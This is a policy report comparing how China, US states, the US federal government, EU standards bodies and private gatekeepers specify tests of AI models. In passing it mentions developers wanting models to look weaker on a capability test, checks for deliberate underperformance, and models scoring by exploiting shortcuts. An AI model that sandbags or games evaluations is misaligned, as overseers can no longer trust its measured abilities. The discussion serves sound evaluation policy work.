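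Registration still gives companies a strong reason to follow the reference method. A company that fails to register loses access to the Chinese public, which could cost the maker of a consumer chatbot far more than a fine. If an official asks how a company tested its model, using the reference method spares it from having to defend a method of its own.

### Whether this is a common specification

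China sets a common format and common pass marks, but each company writes its own questions and decides how to mark the answers. Two companies that both report 92% therefore earned those scores on different tests.

The coverage rules give companies wide discretion over the mix of questions. The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the other 14, for a total of 1,130. A company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. Suppose a model gives clean answers to 85% of questions on the 17 risks and 99% of questions on the rest (these rates are invented). If the company puts all 870 questions into the 17 risks, the model would score about 87% overall and fail. If it puts them into the other 14, the same model would score about 93% and pass.

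The pass mark also applies to all the risks together. A model could give a bad answer to every question on three of the 17 risks and still score 92.5%, if those risks had the minimum 50 questions each and the model answered the rest well. The refusal test would catch some of these failures, but if only 20 questions in a 500-question bank were about terrorism, a model could refuse none of them and still refuse 96% of the bank.

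The judge is even less clearly defined. A company must set procedures and criteria for recognising each risk, which people or software then apply. There is no common rubric for deciding, for example, when an answer "harms the national image". Given how widely Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers disagreed, a 90% pass mark could be lenient or nearly impossible to reach, depending on the judge.

The texts give no margin of error and no rule about retesting after a failure. If a model would give clean answers to 1,780 of the 2,000 questions in a bank, or 89%, a random sample of 1,000 would still reach 90% about 9% of the time. A company that drew five samples would have about a 37% chance of passing that check at least once.

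Companies could also end up teaching to the test. GB/T 45654 suggests that they build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then retest it. But it contains no instruction to keep this bank separate from the one used for the assessment. A company that used the same questions for both would find out how well its model had learned the corrections, but much less about how the model handles new requests.

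The test has no threat model, meaning it doesn't specify an attacker, a number of attempts or any effort to get round the model's safeguards. It also covers little of what worries Western regulators most. The 2024 text tells companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help write malware or create biological weapons, but it sets no test for these abilities. A pass is therefore mainly evidence that a chatbot follows Chinese content rules under ordinary questioning.

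This limited sharing may explain why companies accept the rules. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard. They accepted a common format but kept their question banks private. In the payoff model, this preserves most of the advantage of having one's own test. The editors of the standard's English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that officials can enforce its stricter measures because competition among Chinese AI companies is fierce. Officials and outside testers can at least use the reference method themselves, and a regulator that ran a single question bank of its own on every model would come much closer to a shared specification.

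### What California and New York make developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks and how it uses outside assessors. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. The company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

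New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which would have required something close to a full evaluation specification. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that based it largely on SB 53, which doesn't require such records.

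These laws let developers choose their own tests. A company can satisfy SB 53 with a summary that omits the judge's instructions, the number of attempts and the margin of error. Such a summary wouldn't have explained the gap between Laboratories A and B.

SB 53 could gradually lead developers to use the same evaluation methods, because the framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The law doesn't require any particular standard, but leaving out a well-known one will be awkward in a public document. If several developers cite the same method, the others may find it easier to adopt it than to explain why they haven't. NIST's guidance is an obvious candidate for common use.

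However, SB 53's penalties may discourage companies from committing to precise shared tests. The law requires a company to follow its own framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general can prove a violation much more easily if the company has promised to use a named protocol with a fixed number of trials than if it has promised only to "consider relevant standards". In the formula from the previous section, a precise shared test could therefore slightly raise the chance of a fine. The effect is probably small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that the main duties cover. The opinion of customers and investors likely matters more, and they can act on the disclosures only if they understand them.

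### A classified test in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. Models above a threshold become "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

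The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public may wait longer, since this first release is limited. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

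On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the testing metrics are also secret. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

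There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but a high score here brings government access and perhaps a delay, so a developer might prefer its model to look weaker. A threshold known only to the government makes it harder to aim for a score just below it.

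But developers can't adopt a classified test method, so the test does little to spread common practice. It may be a shared specification inside the government, if officials use the same tasks and scoring for every company. The order allows but doesn't require agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could reveal some of the method.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If the testers used poor prompts or too little computing power, they could underestimate a model, and no outsider could notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards independently. These centres already have secure facilities and don't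 depend on AI companies for money. This would take extra time but allow expert criticism without publishing the test.

### Whether voluntary means voluntary

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies can't really refuse. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to a news report the think tank cites.

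These events came before the framework was finished, so they provide little information about its tests, but they show that the government can delay a release without a licensing law. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the process at that stage opaque and "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Such pressure gives a company a strong reason to consult officials early and stay on good terms with them. But the company doesn't know which judge, sample size or scoring rule would help it, so it has no reason to choose one over another.

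The government has tested models more openly before. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. That December the institute and its British counterpart published results for OpenAI's o1 model. The model solved 45% of 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. Other developers could try the same challenges, but their scores would be comparable only if they used the same tools and number of attempts.

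The agreements provided access for joint research on evaluation but did not oblige the companies to use the institute's methods in their own tests. CAISI is part of NIST, and the 2026 order gives NIST only a consultative role, through the Secretary of Commerce. The order thus moved the leading role in testing cyber capabilities towards agencies used to working in secret.

A separate agreement might produce something more public. In September 2026, six developers signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, they agreed to set standards for those controls in January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These standards could give the six companies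 shared requirements to test against. But the accord is nonbinding, and a standard for controlling models need not include a method for evaluating them.

### Who would write the methods under the bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models, and none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The proposals differ in who would do the testing and how firmly the government would set the criteria.

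The SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies. Because one public body could then write a method and apply it to every developer, this bill is the most likely of the three to produce a shared specification. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but independent verification organisations would do the testing. Unless the regulator gave them a common protocol, each organisation could develop its own, and developers might look for the easiest one. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would leave testers and developers the most freedom.

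The original FRONTIER Act, from July, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's disclosure requirements could continue alongside a federal test.

### Prescription, disclosure and secrecy compared

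Secret government testing could produce the most comparable results, because one tester can use the same tasks, judge and amount of effort on every model. But only officials and the people they choose to tell would benefit. China's system lets outsiders know roughly what a pass involves, but they can't tell whether one company's 92% is better than another's 91%. Disclosure makes results comparable only when developers happen to use similar methods and report them in enough detail.

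China's rules are probably the easiest to game, since a company can write the questions, mark the answers and test again. Under a disclosure law, a company can choose a test that makes it look good, but a critic may notice what its report omits and compare the report with last year's. Developers have little chance to prepare for a secret test, but officials may be inconsistent or favour one company over another, and outsiders would be unable to prove it.

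China has found a useful compromise on how quickly tests change. Companies should update their question banks at least monthly, while the format stays the same. The core pass marks did not change between February 2024 and the national standard's entry into force 21 months later. California's law requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and they can adopt a better test at any time. The US agencies can change a classified test overnight, but a developer whose new model then scores differently may not know whether the model or the test caused the difference.

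China publishes the sampling rule and the pass mark but leaves the questions and the judge to companies. In the US federal test, even the pass mark is secret. A regulator could combine the better features of both by publishing the judge's instructions, the sampling rule and the pass mark while keeping its own questions secret, so that companies would know the standard they had to meet but couldn't prepare answers in advance.

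## How standards bodies write evaluation methods, and how long it takes

In the EU, standards bodies do most of the detailed writing. In these bodies, experts from companies, universities, governments and interest groups agree on technical documents. The two bodies that matter most for the AI Act are CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. By October 2026 they had completed one of the standards that the Commission wanted for the Act, and it covers how a company manages quality, not how to test a model. Government institutes have produced testing guides much faster, but companies do not have to follow them.

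### From a request to the Official Journal

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe how CEN and CENELEC turn a request into a harmonised standard. The main steps are:

1. The Commission sends a request, which names the legal provisions that need standards and sets target dates.
2. A technical committee drafts the text. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany.
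3. The drafters add an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the legal provisions they cover.
4. CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which national bodies and other interested parties comment on the draft.
5. The national standards bodies vote on the final text.
6. The Commission assesses the published standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts with this citation.

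National standards bodies hold the votes. Companies take part through the experts they send, and European Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. JTC 21 had seven such observers when the Commission answered questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission can't rewrite the technical content, but it issues the initial request and assesses the finished standard. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

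The Commission assesses standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. A test of general-purpose models that met these criteria would come close to a shared, formal specification, since it would need to include details such as the judge's exact instructions. Parts of the Code of Practice would probably fail the checklist as they stand. For example, the rule that testers must be as skilled as likely attackers concerns competence.

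### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act was published. The request covered high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and set a deadline of April 2025, which the two bodies missed. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, and they missed that too, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

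The European Commission had asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found basic problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on what they called an exceptional package of measures, aimed at having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would receive these drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any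 comments in the next version of the standard. This saves time, but a national body with a sound technical objection may have to accept the published text until the next version appears.

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That was 41 months after the first request, and the other standards were still in development.

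A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for building and checking its products. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one, and it must include procedures for testing before, during and after development. A company can meet that requirement with tests of its own design.

An international standard for managing AI within a company, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023, and CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards in full. The Commission decided that this one was unsuitable because its overall objective and concept of risk differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards broadly define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well while exposing other people to harm.

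Lawmakers also delayed parts of the law, giving the late standards as one of their reasons. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. This precedent gives a company that dislikes a coming duty a reason to draft standards slowly, whether or not any company has done so.

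The duty to evaluate general-purpose models escaped this delay, because companies could rely on the Code of Practice in place of a standard.

### Why nobody has started on general-purpose models

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice first and base later standards on the results. The delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, and by then changes in technology or law might have made the planned standards less relevant.

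The estimate still looks reasonable a year later. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and the work took 41 months, as it did for EN 18286, the Official Journal would cite the first standard in June 2030. A standard for testing models could easily take longer. EN 18286 covers quality management systems, which companies have run for decades, and its drafters could look to ISO/IEC 42001 for material. Nobody has comparable experience with standard tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or evades human control.

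A good argument for waiting is that the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026 and will learn a great deal from companies' first reports about which methods work.

The long drafting period starts only when the Commission requests a standard, and the Commission doesn't have to request everything at once. It could begin with the parts of a specification that change slowly, such as how to report a judge's instructions or calculate a margin of error, and leave tasks and elicitation for later. Such a request would add little burden even if the Code worked well, since its signatories already have to report how they scored their tests.

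### The proposal for faster standards

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. It expects the regulation to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

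The new average wouldn't make much difference to AI. EN 18286 took less than four years despite the missed deadlines, and four years is a very long time in AI model development. Other parts of the proposal could help more. Companies could use interim documents to support a claim of conformity while the full standard was still being written. The Commission could also make more use of technical specifications from outside the official European bodies, under defined conditions, and other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work. In principle, a test method from a specialist AI organisation might then gain some legal standing without JTC 21 having to write it from scratch.

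In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. Adach lists the current rules' limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, as one of their weaknesses.

The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use "common specifications". These are binding EU acts that it can adopt instead of harmonised standards if it has requested standards and the standards bodies deliver none or inadequate ones. KAN's *Omnibus packages* explains the mechanism. KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, has criticised it. The Commission could act faster because it wouldn't have to wait for a consensus, but it would lose some of the practical knowledge that experts bring to the drafting.

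Article 41 of the AI Act allows common specifications. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it preferred to fill gaps with guidance and was not planning any common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient. The option isn't yet open for general-purpose models because the Commission hasn't requested standards for them, so the standards bodies can't have failed to deliver any. A request would therefore be useful even if the Commission doubted that JTC 21 could meet it, because it would also be the first step toward a common specification.

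### Who writes the drafts

Critics say that large companies dominate EU standard-setting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few big firms were writing rules with legal force while the public couldn't learn who the drafters worked for. It wanted the European Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants name their clients. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry in September 2025 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*).

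The Commission replied that it didn't have the affiliations. Some of its officials can use the online platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents, but the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission argued that drafts are not yet part of EU law, so the court rulings that opened cited standards to the public don't apply to them. It also argued that releasing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

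The Commission answered the charge of dominance by citing a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because "independents" could include the consultants whose clients the complainants want to know about, and a headcount doesn't measure who has time to write the drafts. Funding affects who has that time. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers, an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and gives the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, amounts that a large AI company could spend on a handful of engineers.

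The Commission's stronger reply is that technical standards need people with technical experience, most of whom work in industry. Outsiders also hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. Smaller firms still think they have too little influence in the wider system. In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (December 2026), SBS and two allied organisations asked for stronger representation under the proposed regulation.

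Standards bodies have good reason to include company engineers for their expertise, but that doesn't justify hiding who employs them. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency, though she cannot force it to act (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing affiliations would be particularly useful for evaluation standards. A developer gains from a standard that grants the presumption of conformity while letting it keep its own test, so readers of a vague clause would want to know whether a developer employed the person who wrote it.

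### What the testing guides fix

Several bodies outside the EU's formal system are writing about test methods. ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, have a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, that includes work on red teaming. Its second part applies an older family of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. That family covers vocabulary, test processes, documents and techniques, but whoever runs the test sets the pass mark. CEN and CENELEC could adopt parts of the series as European standards, although the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an international standard won't automatically satisfy the Act.

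In the United States, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. It covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents in three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March and asked, among other things, which of the practices were established and which were only emerging. It had apparently not published a final version by July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a guide that still linked to the draft.

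The Network's guide, which builds on NIST's, is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks, mainly to measure what a model can do. The Network dates from November 2024, so ten governments took at most 20 months to agree on the text, less than half as long as EN 18286 took. Their job was easier because following the guide doesn't affect anyone's legal protection.

| Part of a specification | What the Network's guide recommends | What the evaluator decides |
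|---|---|---|
| Claim | Define precisely what the test measures and what it leaves out | What to measure, and for what decision |
| System under test | Record the model version, the company serving it and whether safeguards are on | Which version and set-up to test |
| Tasks | Check that the items match the objective, and consider contamination | Which benchmark to use |
| Elicitation | Use separate items for exploring, tuning and final scoring; record every change | How many changes to try and when to stop |
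| Threat model | Nothing specific; adversarial testing is outside the guide's scope | The attacker, its access and its number of attempts |
| Judge | Use the same rubric and grader for every model; check the grader against human marks | The rubric, the grader and how much disagreement is acceptable |
| Statistics | Run several trials per item and report uncertainty | The number of items and trials, and how to combine them |
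| Decision rule | None; interpreting results is outside the guide's scope | The pass mark and what follows from failure |

The two emptiest rows, the threat model and the decision rule, are the ones regulators most need when they ask whether a model is safe to release. The guide also excludes tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much it helps people carry out a task. Its reasons are sensible, since these tests raise further problems and other documents deal with some of them. Members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

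Even where the guide is specific, two evaluators can follow it and get results that are hard to compare. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. If a benchmark has no ready-made split, evaluators make their own, so they usually base their final scores on different questions. The final sample is also small. A benchmark of 400 items would leave about 100 for scoring, and if a model solved half of them, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 5 for all 400. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. Publishing one split for each major benchmark would be an easy improvement.

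The advice to check judges against people is more useful, and it would have exposed part of the problem in the example of Laboratories A and B. Their judges disagreed on at least 80 of the 400 answers. If a person had marked each of those answers as harmful or harmless, one of the two judges would have disagreed with the person every time. At least one judge would then have differed from the human marks on 40 or more answers, or at least 10% of the test. But the guide sets no limit for acceptable disagreement, so an evaluator could decide that 90% agreement was good enough.

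### Common tests and customised ones

NIST's draft AI 800-2 promotes consistent evaluation practices, while AI 200-2, its draft framework from August 2026, favours customised ones. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) outlines a four-stage method in which an organisation assembles a set of "events" and tools that produce data on the concepts it cares about. For example, a hospital might test whether a note-taking assistant invents symptoms, which a bank would not need to test.

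This suits buyers, since a common score may be a poor guide to how a system will perform in their own work. It is less suitable for testing dangerous abilities, because whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't depend on which company sells it, and regulators need to compare results across models. The Network's guide is firmer here than AI 200-2 because it at least keeps the scoring the same for every model.

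An organisation can combine the two approaches by running shared tests alongside its customised ones. A hospital could run a common test for harmful advice and add its own test for invented symptoms. But in the framework that California's SB 53 requires, a developer could cite NIST's advice on customised testing to justify a test that nobody else uses.

Government bodies also disagree somewhat about how much to publish. According to AISI's account, Canada's AI safety institute favours maximum transparency about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold dangerous material and details of successful attacks. The US government keeps its classified cyber test far more secret.

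### Why management standards come first

The first AI standard in the EU is about management, probably because an auditor can check whether a company has a testing procedure and follows it. Writing the test itself is harder, because independent laboratories have to be able to run it and get similar results. Bisconti and Galisai say this is difficult for AI because the same model can give different answers to the same question, a small change in the data can sharply lower its score, and developers keep updating their models after the test.

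They also argue that a general standard can't set useful pass marks for every kind of AI. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define families of tests and the evidence companies must keep, while separate standards for fields such as medicine or transport set the pass marks.

This argument is convincing for high-risk systems, because they do very different jobs, but it is weaker for the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice already gives all its signatories the same four subjects to test, and a dangerous level of help with a cyberattack is much the same whichever model provides it. Standards bodies could reasonably set common thresholds for these models if they could agree on how to measure the help.

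To handle the variation in results, Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that a standard could define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property, without requiring identical outputs. A laboratory would first run the test with fixed settings, then vary the conditions in controlled ways and report how much the score changed. For the chatbot in Zhang's study, the laboratory would report the full range of scores across the different wordings of the judge's instructions, instead of a single figure. The standard could then specify how wide a range is acceptable.

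Critics also complain that standards go out of date faster than anyone can write them. As with regulation, this objection applies more strongly to fixed tasks than to rules on reporting. If drafters chose a benchmark in 2027 for a standard published in 2030, models might already have mastered it or been trained on the answers. Elicitation is also hard to specify in advance, because techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities change quickly, and an outdated one can make a dangerous model look harmless. A standard could require evaluators to match the best published technique, but that requirement would be vague in much the same way as "state of the art".

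A standard that covered only management would do little to make developers' tests more alike. A developer could follow it, gain the presumption of conformity and keep its private test, so it would have no legal reason to adopt a shared one. To prevent this, the Commission would have to ask for test methods when it sends a request for general-purpose models, and refuse to cite the standard if it let each company choose its own.

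## Auditors, buyers and insurers who can refuse untested systems

An auditor can withhold a certificate, a buyer can buy elsewhere, an insurer can decline cover and a journal can reject a paper. Because each controls something a developer wants, each can require a stated test without waiting for a general law. A customer's requirements can also be stricter than a standards body's.

In the first section's payoff model, a developer that switches alone to a shared test gains v and gives up p + c. Suppose a gatekeeper controls business worth G and deals only with developers that pass the shared test. If r is a developer's chance of passing, switching pays when

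v − p − c + rG > 0

With the earlier numbers (v = 3, p = 2, c = 2), rG has to exceed one point. A gatekeeper with little business to withhold won't reach that. Ten buyers who each ask for a different test won't either, because the developer then has to switch ten times and no test becomes the common one.

### Encryption and clinical trials

US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive unclassified information must use hardware or software certified under FIPS 140, a NIST security standard. NIST issued FIPS 140-1 in January 1994 and opened a validation programme with the Canadian government in July 1995. Agencies could waive the standard until a 2002 law on federal information security ended the waivers. NIST now tells agencies to treat data encrypted with uncertified hardware or software as unencrypted.

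The vendor pays an accredited private laboratory, which follows NIST's published test requirements. Its checks include whether each algorithm produces the right outputs for given inputs. The two governments then review the laboratory's report and decide whether to issue a certificate. By 2024 they had issued more than 4,500. In an early NIST tally of 164 modules, laboratories found security flaws in about half.

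The scheme works because few vendors can ignore a customer as large as the federal government, and because a laboratory can check whether encryption gives the right answers. But a significant change to a module requires fresh validation, so a certified product may lack its vendor's latest security fixes. A shared specification also spreads its flaws to the products that follow it. From 2006 NIST's approved methods included a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST dropped in 2014 after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had built a back door into it.

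Medical journals can set conditions on what they publish. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would consider trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had put them on a public register before enrolment. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of trials on the main US register rose 73%, from 13,153 in May to 22,714 in October.

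The rule spread quickly because registering cost little and rival journals adopted the rule together, so researchers couldn't avoid it by submitting to the next-best journal. Checking was weaker, and companies left the primary outcome field blank for about a quarter of the 2,670 studies they added in those months. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 published trials and found that fewer than half were adequately registered. Of the adequately registered trials, 31% showed discrepancies between registered and published outcomes.

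Registration also left every team free to design its own trial. Under an AI equivalent, a developer would file its evaluation specification before running the test. That would stop it from later choosing the judge that gave it the best score, but it wouldn't make its result comparable with a rival's. FIPS 140 is a better model for a shared specification, though it is harder to copy.

### What an audit of a frontier developer would cover

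*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to verify leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released.

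The proposal grades audits by how much confidence a reader should place in them, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they must have more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

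The levels grade the depth of an investigation, so two AAL-2 audits could use entirely different tests. The proposal calls for a standard process and report structure but would let auditors choose the methods. Its most useful rule for test specifications is that auditors should be able to set the metrics and criteria themselves, rather than just confirm a method the company had already picked, as a weak audit would. An audit's conclusions would lapse if the company changed the model in a way that broke one of the audit's assumptions.

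Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the work, and their employers would benefit if audits became a condition of sale.

### How much an evaluator can see

An outside evaluator can run only the tests that its access allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. These are separate from the assurance levels above, and each combines access to the model with information about it. The researchers match the levels to the terms that the EU Code of Practice uses for "appropriate" access, though this is their own reading and the Code doesn't spell it out.

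| Access level | What the evaluator can do | Information | When it might be enough | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A large jump in capability | "State of the art" |
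| AL3, white-box | Inspect all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, cases where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability. A model that refuses a question about explosives may or may not know the answer. An evaluator can find out by testing a version without the refusal training or, with white-box access, by training the refusals away. Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks. Even grey-box access can let an evaluator work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities the model returns.

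Time matters as much as access. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, whereas the Code gives 20 business days as its example for most tests. An evaluator with five days will probably run the tests it already has. A gatekeeper that wants comparable results therefore has to specify the test, the access and the time. Otherwise, a developer could make the same test easier to pass by giving the tester less access and time.

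### OpenAI's terms for its examiners

In May 2026, OpenAI published its view of what outside evaluators should do. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* sorts the claims a test can support into three types: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. Each type needs a different scaffold, which OpenAI calls a harness. A test of peak ability needs the strongest credible set-up for that model, a safeguard test needs the best attack the assumed adversary could carry out, and a comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model.

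The guidance gives good reasons for reporting these choices. When UK AISI raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Honest evaluators could also publish different estimates for the same model, depending on whether they count successes in which the model exploited a shortcut. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after excluding those successes.

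OpenAI wants reports to state the claim, the content of the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems such as contamination and deliberate underperformance. This list covers much of an evaluation specification, but it omits the judge's exact instructions, a margin of error and a pass mark.

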